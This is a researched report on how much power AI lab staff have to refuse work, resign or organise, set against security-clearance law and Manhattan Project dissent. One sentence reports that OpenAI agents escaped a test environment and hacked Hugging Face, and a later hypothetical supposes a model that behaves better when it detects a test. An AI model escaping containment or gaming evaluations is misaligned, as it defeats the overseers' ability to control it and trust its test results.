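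Staff probably deserve some credit for the changes. Several had criticised the deal in public, including Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist whose post on X drew nearly 500,000 views, and Altman first wrote his explanation for employees. But customers were also cancelling their accounts and switching to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's App Store. The Decoder points out that both kinds of pressure came before the new clauses. Customers may have mattered more, because they had already left, while few if any employees had.

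#### Resignations in protest

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on "principle" (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that could kill without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Early reports called her the head of hardware and robotics. The Decoder (2026) later corrected this, saying that she wasn't a researcher and that other people led the two divisions.

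OpenAI said it had no plans to replace her, according to TechBriefly (2026). Her resignation didn't cause the renegotiation, which had already begun, and doesn't seem to have led to further changes in the contract. But it did get her objection into the national press, which an internal complaint probably wouldn't have done.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to NDTV, he left before his equity vested. A warning is more believable when someone gives up money to deliver it. But a large lab can easily survive losing one researcher, and it's hard to point to anything either company did differently because of these departures.

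### When staff and management agreed

#### The 2023 threat to leave OpenAI

The most powerful collective threat by AI staff came after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that the remaining directors resign and that Altman return. Mobile World Live reports that they also wanted the former president, Greg Brockman, to return and two people they named to become independent directors.

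The threat was credible because leaving would have been easy. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees" (quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*). *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, competing with Microsoft to recruit them. If most of the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company with hardly anyone to do its work.

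Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The staff threat must have weighed heavily. But according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, investors were also trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft, the largest of them, had signalled that it wouldn't object. The employees also had a financial reason to sign, since their shares might have become almost worthless if the company collapsed.

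The staff were opposing authority in the sense that the board legally controlled OpenAI. They were also helping the chief executive, Sam Altman, to overrule a board whose job included being able to overrule him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped dismiss Altman, then signed the letter and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's decision. The case shows that AI staff can have enormous leverage when they act together, but not that 97% of them would sign a letter against a popular chief executive who wanted to build something dangerous.

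#### The court brief

After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting the company's legal challenge. They argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. Irpan, who signed the brief, emphasises in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (2026) that everyone signed in a personal capacity.

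The brief does not fit neatly into either category. The employees agreed with a rival's management and opposed the government. Those at OpenAI also came close to criticising their own employer, which had just taken work from the company they were defending. None of this required them to stop working, so they voiced their views without threatening to refuse work or quit.

Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic and temporarily blocked the ban. FedScoop reports that Microsoft and a federal employees' union had also filed briefs, and Anthropic had its own lawyers, so there is no good way to tell how much the researchers' brief contributed. Their technical expertise may have been useful to the judge, and their willingness to defend a competitor was unusual.

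#### Pacing the Frontier

A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were especially worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

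*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows 1,134 signatories at launch, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. If OpenAI had 4,500 to 8,000 employees at the time, 4% to 7% of them signed. The total had passed 1,200 by the day after launch.

Many of the signatories were managers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and two of his co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early June, almost two months before its employees signed, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to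 pause.

The signatories didn't ask their employers to slow down immediately, so a manager could support them without giving up any training runs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of those he had spoken to wanted the option of pausing later rather than a pause now, with someone outside the companies to confirm that everyone had paused.

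Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote that survival required slowing the race. His position might one day bring him into conflict with management, but signing the statement didn't show what he or his colleagues would do then. Altman said OpenAI had paused some training that summer, but he attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident, not to a demand from staff.

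The statement could still be useful to staff. Its 867 named signatories, who work at competing companies, now know that others share their concern, and they can cite it if their employers later oppose the measures they endorsed.

Leverage can also be hard to see when staff and managers agree. A chief executive who knows that many researchers care about safety may support a statement or turn down a contract before anyone complains. Anthropic may have resisted the Pentagon partly because its managers expected staff to object otherwise, though there is no direct evidence of this. A list of public disputes would miss such cases, so it may understate how much influence staff have.

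### What limits staff leverage

Frontier labs pay employees partly in equity that vests, meaning they earn it gradually. A researcher with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would give up $3 million by resigning after one year. If the company's value triples, so does the amount they would give up. Someone whose savings depend on a lab's success can also have a reason to hope that its next model comes out on time. OpenAI's old exit terms were harsher than ordinary vesting because they put at risk equity that people had already earned.

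Confidentiality agreements make it harder for outsiders to judge a complaint. The "right to warn" signatories wrote that these agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". A researcher may be able to say they are worried but not publish the test result that worried them, so the company can dismiss the warning as speculation.

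Most private employers in the United States can also fire someone without giving a reason, as long as they don't have an illegal one. Fear of being fired may help explain why almost a quarter of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" at launch withheld their names, even though senior managers had signed. Some may simply have wanted to avoid publicity. Layoffs elsewhere in the technology industry have probably made people more cautious. The former Google employee who spoke to Nolan thought that cost-cutting had weakened staff and made it harder for them to organise.

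Competitors also limit staff leverage by taking over work that staff persuade their own company to refuse. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed in July 2025 (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School complained that the companies let the government play them off against each other when they could have stood together.

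Competition between AI labs lets a researcher quit without losing much, but it can also make winning an argument at their own lab pointless if another lab will do what theirs has refused to do.

### How the cases compare on the four conditions

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Hard to replace" covers how much the employer depends on its staff and, in the military cases, how much the Pentagon depends on the company.

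| Case | Knew what was happening | Could find allies | Could afford to act | Hard to replace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Partly; Google had tried to hide its role | Strong | Fairly strong | Moderate for Google; weak for the Pentagon | Google let the contract lapse and later dropped its weapons pledge |
| OpenAI staff threat, 2023 | Partly; the board had explained little | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong | Altman returned |
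| Exit agreements and "right to warn", 2024 | Strong | Weak | Weak for current staff | Weak | OpenAI changed its exit terms before the letter; the letter's own effect is unclear |
| Letters on the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Partly; most of the contract text was secret | Fairly strong across companies | Largely untested | Weak for the Pentagon | OpenAI amended its deal; Google accepted broad military use |
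| Protest resignations, 2026 | Partly | Weak; each person left alone | Possible, at a high personal cost | Weak | No clear change |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong, since managers signed too | Untested | Anthropic and OpenAI already supported the aim |

The 2023 threat is the only case that rates very highly on three conditions. It rates lower on knowledge but still worked, because staff could force the board to back down without knowing whether the board had been right. Knowledge may therefore matter more for choosing a good cause than for winning.

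The Maven and Pentagon cases suggest that employees can change what their company does more easily than what the government gets. In 2018, Google's staff were valuable enough for managers to give up a growing business, but the Pentagon didn't need Google in particular. OpenAI's staff may have helped win better terms in 2026, but by then the Pentagon had several labs to choose from.

In these cases, staff never tried to stop a lab from training a model that its managers wanted to train. Refusing to train a model could be powerful because the people refusing would be the hardest to replace. But it would need far more support than staff have shown when opposing management. At OpenAI, 747 people were ready to leave in support of their chief executive, while 93 had signed the letter on the Pentagon's terms by the day after he made his deal.

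## What would a security clearance change for someone who wants to refuse, resign or organise?

Researchers with security clearances could still resign, and could still decline a task if they were willing to risk their jobs. The clearance would mainly make it harder to explain their decision publicly, find colleagues who agreed, and keep working in the same field. The ban on strikes applies to federal employees, so it wouldn't cover a cleared researcher employed by a private lab.

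### What a cleared researcher could say

Clearance holders sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see classified information. ISOO's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, from the office that oversees the classification system, describes the agreement as a contract with the United States. The signer promises never to disclose classified information to an unauthorised person. Signers cannot negotiate the wording, and anyone who refuses to sign loses access and possibly their job.

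The promise covers conversations, unmarked documents, and information that an agency is in the process of classifying, but not information that officials might classify later. Signers are liable only if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the information was secret and that they were exposing it. That protects people who make honest mistakes, but it may not reassure researchers on an AGI project, where almost any remark about a model's abilities could be secret.

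A leak doesn't release staff from their promise of secrecy. If a newspaper published an inaccurate account of a training run, staff who knew it was wrong couldn't correct it until officials declassified the facts.

The government can ask a court to stop a disclosure, sue for damages, and claim any money the person made from it. It can also prosecute under section 793 of the federal criminal code, part of the Espionage Act, which sets a maximum of ten years in prison for wilfully giving "information relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to it. If the person disclosed information rather than documents, they must also have had reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help a foreign country.

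The section doesn't require the information to be classified, so it can apply to people without clearances. It also punishes conspiracy, so if a dozen researchers agreed to give secret test results to a journalist and one of them took a step towards doing so, all twelve could face the same penalty. Signing an internal letter of objection wouldn't carry this risk if the letter stayed among people entitled to read it.

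#### Review before publication

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised in 1968 to get the agency's approval before publishing anything about it, but he published a book about its work in South Vietnam without showing it to the agency first. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. The U.S. Supreme Court still held that he had broken the agency's trust, and it awarded the government his profits from the book. He had already received about $60,000. He also had to submit his future writing for review.

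Three justices dissented, calling the remedy "unprecedented and drastic" when no secret had come out. The majority thought the CIA could recognise dangerous details that an author might miss. It also wanted a penalty the government could enforce without revealing more secrets in court.

The ruling in Snepp's case doesn't allow the government to suppress an opinion just because it is embarrassing. The government conceded that he had a right to publish unclassified material. If a reviewer and an author couldn't agree, the agency would have to ask a court to block publication. The penalty covers only money earned from the breach, so a researcher who posted a warning for free would have no profits to forfeit but could still lose their clearance.

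Whether an AI researcher would need approval to publish depends on what they sign besides the standard agreement. That agreement doesn't require review before publication, according to ISOO's booklet, which reproduces a form from 2000. But under a federal rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prepublication review*, everyone with access to sensitive compartmented information must sign an agreement that does require it. In 1988 GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that agencies also used specialised agreements for many special access programs. A cleared AGI project would probably involve one or both kinds of access.

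The agreement for compartmented information lasts for life and covers both factual writing and "a work of fiction". In *Edgar v. Haines*, a federal appeals court upheld four agencies' prepublication review systems as reasonable. Judge Niemeyer (2021) compared them to a funnel, because a wide range of writing goes in for review but only the sensitive parts are removed.

One of the five former employees who brought the case reported waiting 11 months for the CIA to review a book called *Whistleblower at the CIA*. Another eventually published about 80% of the material that reviewers had first removed from his manuscript, which suggests that they had removed far too much. A third said that the prepublication review requirement had dissuaded him from writing some pieces. No trial tested these allegations, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case. Knight Institute's *Supreme Court Declines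 to Hear Challenge to Intelligence Agencies Unconstitutional Censorship Systems* says that the rules affect millions of people.

Even a prompt prepublication review could be too slow for a protest. The Defense Department's rules ask both employees and contractors to submit articles at least ten working days before publication. When OpenAI staff criticised their company's Pentagon deal in 2026, the company was renegotiating it within four days.

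A researcher could probably write "I resigned because we are moving too fast" without submitting it for review, because it doesn't describe any secret work. But a company or agency could easily dismiss the statement, and the researcher couldn't respond by publishing the evidence.

### Losing the clearance

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine repair base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a security clearance, citing criminal convictions, some of which he hadn't disclosed, and past problems with alcohol. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

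In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board couldn't decide whether the Navy had been right to deny an employee a clearance. Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that no one has a "right" to a clearance. Officials may grant one only when doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so they should resolve doubts against the applicant.

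The board would normally have asked whether the evidence made the government's case more likely than not. If officials thought there was a 30% chance that a researcher had passed documents to a rival, they couldn't justify dismissing the researcher for misconduct under that test, but they could refuse them a clearance.

The board can still check whether the agency followed the required procedures, whether the job needed a clearance, whether the agency had denied one, and whether the employee could feasibly have transferred to a nonsensitive job. Egan could also see the evidence, respond to it, and appeal within the Navy. Someone in his position can therefore dispute the facts, but only before officials in the executive branch.

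Contractors' employees usually get a hearing too. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court sided with an engineer who had lost his clearance without being allowed to question his accusers. President Eisenhower then issued an order that generally gives contractors' employees written reasons, a hearing and a chance to cross-examine witnesses. A department head can bypass these steps when national security requires it.

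The hearing is about the clearance itself. A manager could instead decide that a researcher no longer has a "need to know" about part of the project. That generally doesn't count as a finding against the researcher, so it wouldn't lead to a hearing. A manager could easily sideline a critic this way, and the motive would be hard to prove.

ISOO's booklet says the government can't fire or otherwise discipline a contractor's employee for a disclosure, but it can revoke the person's clearance, stop the contractor from using them on classified projects, and try to end the contract. A lab with plenty of unclassified work could keep the employee. Everyone in the project Harris and Harris propose would need a clearance, so losing one would probably mean leaving, as it did for Egan. A researcher could also lose unvested equity, and would have to report the revocation when applying for a clearance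 in future.

#### Retaliation

It isn't clear whether courts would help someone who lost a clearance for dissenting. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to consider a Justice Department employee's constitutional claims over a revoked clearance. The Stanford Law Review symposium *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* explains that the court refused because Congress hadn't made these decisions reviewable.

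The case of the lawyer Mark Zaid may show the limits of that rule. Trump revoked his clearance in March 2025. In December, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) called this "retribution" for representing whistleblowers and other clients with complaints against the government. The court also found that the government had denied him the process other people get, and restored his clearance.

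The government appealed. Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that Zaid's lawyer said his client had received no notice, investigation or chance to appeal. He argued that this complete departure from normal procedure allowed the courts to intervene. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer said courts couldn't review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the president did so because the holder refused to pay a $1 million bribe.

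On 14 May 2026, the judges who heard Zaid's appeal also heard one about Trump's orders against several law firms, which had included stripping them of clearances. Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* says that the government named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the only remedies. If the government wins, a president angry about a protest at an AI lab could suspend every clearance there without accusing anyone individually. The Knight Institute listed Zaid's appeal as awaiting a decision.

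Other courts have left a little room for lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) describes an April ruling against a man who said officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination. The court held that *Egan* limits what judges may review but doesn't deprive them of jurisdiction. This could help an employee if the government failed to raise the limit in time, but that will probably seldom happen.

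In July another appeals court ordered two intelligence agencies to let officers fired over diversity-related assignments appeal their dismissals (Law360, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). The government asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*). A right to appeal is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will get their job back.

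Even a victory for Zaid might protect researchers only from blatant retaliation. He could point to a public order from the president, and the government hardly disputed the motive. A researcher whose manager quietly cited a foreign relative as a security concern would have a much weaker case.

Some federal employees without access to secrets face similar limits. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2013) addressed whether *Egan* also stops the board from reviewing an agency's decision that someone is unfit for a "sensitive" job. An appeals court had held that it does, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place in 2014. Some uncleared staff at a government AI lab could therefore also have little protection.

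### Knowing enough to object

A cleared researcher who wants to share classified information with a colleague must first check that the colleague has clearance and a need to know. If a safety test produces a worrying result, the researcher can't simply ask the team next door whether it has seen the same thing, and may not know that the other team is running a similar test.

Compartmentalization can also hide what the work is for. Someone improving a model's ability to plan might be helping to design medicines, military operations or a more powerful successor. A person who would refuse to work on one of these needs to know which one their work is for.

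Dividing the work into compartments makes it harder for staff to count their allies. In the earlier team of 300, 200 people would refuse a task if at least 100 colleagues joined them. If that team were split into ten compartments of 30, with 20 of the willing people in each, a willing researcher who persuaded everyone else in their compartment to reveal their views would find 19 allies. Even if five compartments shared what they had learned, each willing person would know of only 99 others, one fewer than they needed.

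In practice, the barriers would be less complete. People eat lunch together, move between teams, and form opinions about their managers. Need-to-know rules don't prevent two researchers from telling each other they think the project is reckless, as long as they leave out secret details. Staff who run the computers or security systems may also work across several compartments and have a better idea of how widespread the worry is. But closer monitoring of staff would probably make these conversations less common.

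### Organising and striking

A security clearance doesn't take away the right to join a union or strike. These rights depend mostly on who the employer is.

#### Federal employees

Federal law (5 U.S.C. § 7311) bars anyone who strikes against the government from holding a federal job, and striking is also a crime punishable by up to a year and a day in prison. Federal researchers who jointly refused to work on a training run would probably be striking even if they kept doing their other work, because labour law generally treats a concerted slowdown or interruption as a strike. It's less clear whether a threat to resign together would count.

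In 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. The government kept many planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff. The fired controllers were highly skilled and took years to replace fully, so being hard to replace doesn't always stop a government from firing people.

Most federal employees can still join unions, but not all of those unions have the right to bargain. The law excludes the CIA and the National Security Agency from bargaining. It also lets the president exclude other bodies whose main function is intelligence, investigation or national security, if bargaining would conflict with national security. In March 2025 Trump used this power in Executive Order 14251 to exclude a large part of the federal government, including nearly all of the Energy Department. A second order in August added more agencies. Unions have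 challenged the exclusions in court.

If the Energy Department oversaw an AGI project, as Harris and Harris expect, the 2025 order would prevent the department's own employees on the project from making managers bargain with a union. The order wouldn't cover staff at a private lab that the department supervised, since they wouldn't be federal employees.

Federal employment does give individual objectors some protections. Outside the main intelligence agencies, the law forbids managers to punish an employee for refusing an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation. A researcher could rely on this if told to skip a legally required safety test, but not if they refused to work on a legal training run because they considered it too dangerous.

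#### Contractors' employees

The National Labor Relations Act lets most private employees form unions, strike, and act together for "mutual aid or protection". Cleared employees keep these rights. In 2015 about 1,100 workers went on strike at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. At Sandia National Laboratories, another part of the nuclear weapons programme, unions represent trades workers, office staff and guards.

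These examples show that secrecy and organised labour can coexist even in nuclear weapons work. But the Pantex workers went on strike over benefits, and they weren't research scientists trying to stop a weapon. AI researchers trying to stop a project would be making a demand that managers and officials might find much harder to concede.

Labour law might not protect staff who organised against a training run. It covers employees acting on their interests as employees, and a company could argue that a training run is a product decision. Staff could reply that an AI capable of killing everyone threatens their own safety at work, which is a new argument but not obviously a bad one. Senior researchers who supervise others would have less protection because the law excludes supervisors.

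The president can also ask a court to suspend a large strike for 80 days if it threatens national health or safety. President Truman used this power in a 1948 dispute at the atomic laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The delay could give the project enough time to finish a training run or find replacements.

The National Labor Relations Act doesn't apply to federal agencies or companies that the government wholly owns. Full nationalisation could therefore remove a lab's staff from the act's protection and put them under the federal strike ban. A defence contract or a joint venture with private shareholders would be much less likely to do so.

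### Leaving, and what follows a person out

A cleared researcher can resign. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and courts don't normally force people to perform employment contracts. The Taft-Hartley Act, the 1947 law that created the 80-day suspension, also bars courts from compelling an individual employee to work without their consent.

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept certain defence orders and fill them before others, but it explicitly excludes "contracts of employment". The government might be able to order a lab to supply a model, but it couldn't use the act to order a particular researcher to build it. The lab could still offer that researcher more money or threaten to fire them.

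Military service is the main exception. The Supreme Court has upheld conscription, and Congress could in principle authorise a draft of people with AI skills, but only by passing a new law. People who volunteer for the armed forces can't quit whenever they like and must obey lawful orders. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, into its Reserve. A researcher who accepted a similar commission could give up more freedom than one who only got a clearance.

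A nondisclosure agreement remains in force after someone resigns and their clearance becomes inactive, so they can use their general skills in another job but not the project's secret methods. After five years of classified research, they may also have few recent publications.

Leaving could mean giving up much more if one national project had absorbed most of the frontier labs. A researcher would be legally free to leave that project but might have nowhere else to do comparable work.

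### A letter with 100 signatures

Suppose a researcher finds evidence that a model behaves better when it detects a test. The next training run starts in 15 working days, and the researcher wants 100 colleagues to sign a letter asking managers to postpone the run. The project has 300 researchers, with no internal barriers between them unless it is classified, in which case they are split into ten equal compartments.

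At a private lab without clearances, the researcher could post the letter and the test result in a company chat and perhaps get 100 signatures in a day. The company might delete the post or fire the researcher, and labour law might not protect them. Publishing the result could also break a confidentiality agreement. But the signatories would know what they were signing and who else had signed, and they could threaten to stop work.

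A cleared employee of a contractor would probably have to write the letter on a secure system. If only their own compartment had a need to know about the test, they could show the letter to only 29 colleagues. To get 100 signatures, they would need a vaguer letter, perhaps one asking for an independent review before any new training run. Fewer people might sign without seeing the evidence, and managers could tell those who did that they didn't understand the situation. If the group needed approval to publish even the vaguer letter, a review of ten working days would leave only five before the run began.

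Those who signed could still threaten to strike. If labour law protected their protest, a private employer could be breaking the law by firing them, but a labour board couldn't restore their clearances.

Cleared federal employees would have the same trouble collecting signatures. As a group, they could ask managers to delay the run, but threatening to stop work together could cost them their jobs and lead to prosecution. They would have stronger protection against ordinary dismissal, at least once they had finished any trial period. They would also have some First Amendment protection against their employer, though little for what they said in their official duties, which might include the test report. Federal law gives them a right to petition Congress "individually or collectively", so all 100 could sign a letter to a member, as long as they sent any classified details only to people authorised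 to receive them.

The table shows the cause of each difference.

| What the researcher wants to do | Uncleared lab employee | Cleared contractor's employee | Cleared federal employee | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show colleagues the test result | Yes, within company rules | Only those with a clearance and a need to know | Only those with a clearance and a need to know | Clearance |
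| Publish the letter | Company may object | Government review likely | Government review likely | Clearance |
| Keep the job after a dispute | Weak protection | Weak protection; may also lose clearance | Better protection from dismissal, but may lose clearance | Both |
| Threaten a strike | Generally yes | Generally yes; a court may suspend a large strike | No | Federal employment |
| Bargain through a union | Yes, if colleagues form one | Yes, if colleagues form one | Not in an excluded agency | Federal employment |
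| Resign | Yes | Yes, with lifelong secrecy | Yes, with lifelong secrecy | Clearance adds the secrecy |

An uncleared federal employee working on unclassified AI would be in almost the opposite position to the cleared contractor's employee. They could show the test to all 299 colleagues and collect the signatures within hours, but the group couldn't lawfully strike.

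## What became of dissent inside the Manhattan Project?

The congressional commission's model for an AGI project was the Manhattan Project, the secret US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs. In July 1945 about 150 of the programme's scientists signed petitions that, in various wordings, asked for Japan to have a chance to surrender before an unrestricted atomic attack. President Truman probably never saw them. Within months, however, many project scientists were campaigning openly against an Army-backed bill on atomic energy, and they got much of what they wanted.

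### How Groves divided the work

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted extreme compartmentalization, according to Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) notes that many workers didn't know they were making a bomb. At Oak Ridge, a large Tennessee site that produced bomb material, ordinary workers saw huge quantities of material go in and nothing come out.

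Scientists below the top ranks of the Manhattan Project often knew a lot about it. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest calls the claim that only a few people at the top understood the project "ridiculous mythology." He worked on the project as a young chemist at Oak Ridge and signed one of the petitions.

Even people who knew about the bomb could have trouble finding each other. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how young scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) began discussing the bomb's consequences in 1944, unaware that senior colleagues there, including James Franck and Leo Szilard, were already doing so. The Army ordered the younger group to meet only in twos and threes. The rules delayed them, but they held seminars anyway and later joined the senior scientists.

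Groves had to allow more discussion at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others insisted that they couldn't do science his way. One of the hardest problems was implosion, squeezing the bomb's core evenly with carefully shaped explosives, which required physicists and explosives experts to understand each other's work. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), the physicist recalls regular meetings of section heads at which Oppenheimer summarised problems so clearly that people from other fields could follow. The site was remote and guarded, which presumably made Groves more willing to accept discussion inside it.

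Rotblat also remembered evening gatherings of 20 or 25 people. They discussed politics, such as whether to divide Germany after the war, but mostly avoided the question of using the bomb. The openness Oppenheimer had won helped people solve technical problems, but it didn't automatically lead them to question the project.

### The Franck Report

In the spring of 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy. Four scientists advised the committee: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, and Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

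Compton briefed the Met Lab's staff the next day, but it isn't clear how much he told them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says he reported the committee's conclusions, but Byers thinks he left out the advice on immediate use. If she is right, the scientists who then started writing to the government didn't know that the committee had already made the recommendation they were trying to influence.

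Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) finished *The Franck Report* on 11 June 1945. They were a committee of seven that included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, one of the discoverers of plutonium. Their argument had four steps.

1. The United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics.
2. Without international control, an arms race would follow.
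3. A surprise attack on Japan would cost the United States the trust it needed to negotiate such control.
4. So it should first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place.

This was mostly an argument about American interests, and a government could accept it without sharing the writers' moral views. The writers were also careful not to claim too much, stating in the preamble that the project's scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy (reproduced in FAS, *The "Franck Report"*, 1945).

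Compton sent the report to Stimson with a covering memo in which he said that the four scientific advisers would look at it and complained that it ignored two considerations. Byers points out that the report discussed both. The advisers replied four days later, on 16 June, in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945). They acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed about the bomb but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

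Stimson's advisers therefore had the dissenters' case in writing seven weeks before Hiroshima, and the dissenters fully understood the weapon they advised against using. Compton's role was awkward because he had forwarded the report, criticised it in his own memo, and then helped to judge it. A dissenter at the Met Lab had no obvious way to reach the advisers without going through him.

### The Chicago poll

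In July Compton asked for a poll of the Met Lab's scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, explains the procedure. Farrington Daniels, a chemist, gave eight section chiefs secret extracts from Compton's letter, and the chiefs showed them individually to members of their groups. Each person read five options and put the number of the closest one in an envelope. Daniels then collected the extracts and destroyed them. About two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled took part. (His memo dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, which was a Wednesday. Historians usually give 12 July.)

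| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way, with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
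| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was badly worded. It could mean destroying a naval base or setting the bomb off somewhere harmless. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who administered the project from Oak Ridge, added the option's 69 votes to the 23 and concluded that 61% favoured military use. In 1960 U.S. News & World Report added the same 69 votes to the 39 and concluded that 72% favoured a demonstration followed by another chance to surrender.

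Both calculations are correct, but the magazine's reading fits the wording better, because all 108 of those voters wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb. Only 19 of the 150 chose an option that ruled out military use. The typical Met Lab scientist seems to have wanted a warning and would probably have accepted an attack if Japan ignored it.

The poll gave Compton a fairly good idea of what his staff thought. It was less useful to the staff, who voted individually, and Daniels's memo includes no plan to tell them the result.

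### Szilard's petition

Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had helped start the project by drafting the letter Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. In 1945 he tried to see Roosevelt about the danger of an arms race, but Roosevelt died before they could meet. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's Secretary of State. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage.

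After his private efforts failed, Szilard wrote a petition. *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings* quotes his first version, dated 3 July, which called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the present phase of the war. Some colleagues objected to the wording. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, was milder. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had knowingly refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

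Szilard sent the first version of his petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In Szilard (1945), *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he argued that they should speak up because the public didn't know about the bomb, so only people who had worked on it could form an opinion. He also told them they could sign without risking life or liberty, although they might annoy the people in charge.

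That was too optimistic in his own case. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (1945) shows that on the same day Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, about Cherwell's 1943 conversation with Szilard. If Szilard had revealed secrets in that conversation, Groves might have been able to charge him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

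#### Who signed

The researcher Gene Dannen lists 70 signatories from Chicago on the final petition, though other counts give 67 or 68. They included Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, and an assistant director of the laboratory. Many were junior chemists, physicists and research assistants, and two belonged to the Army's Special Engineer Detachment, which assigned soldiers with technical training to the project.

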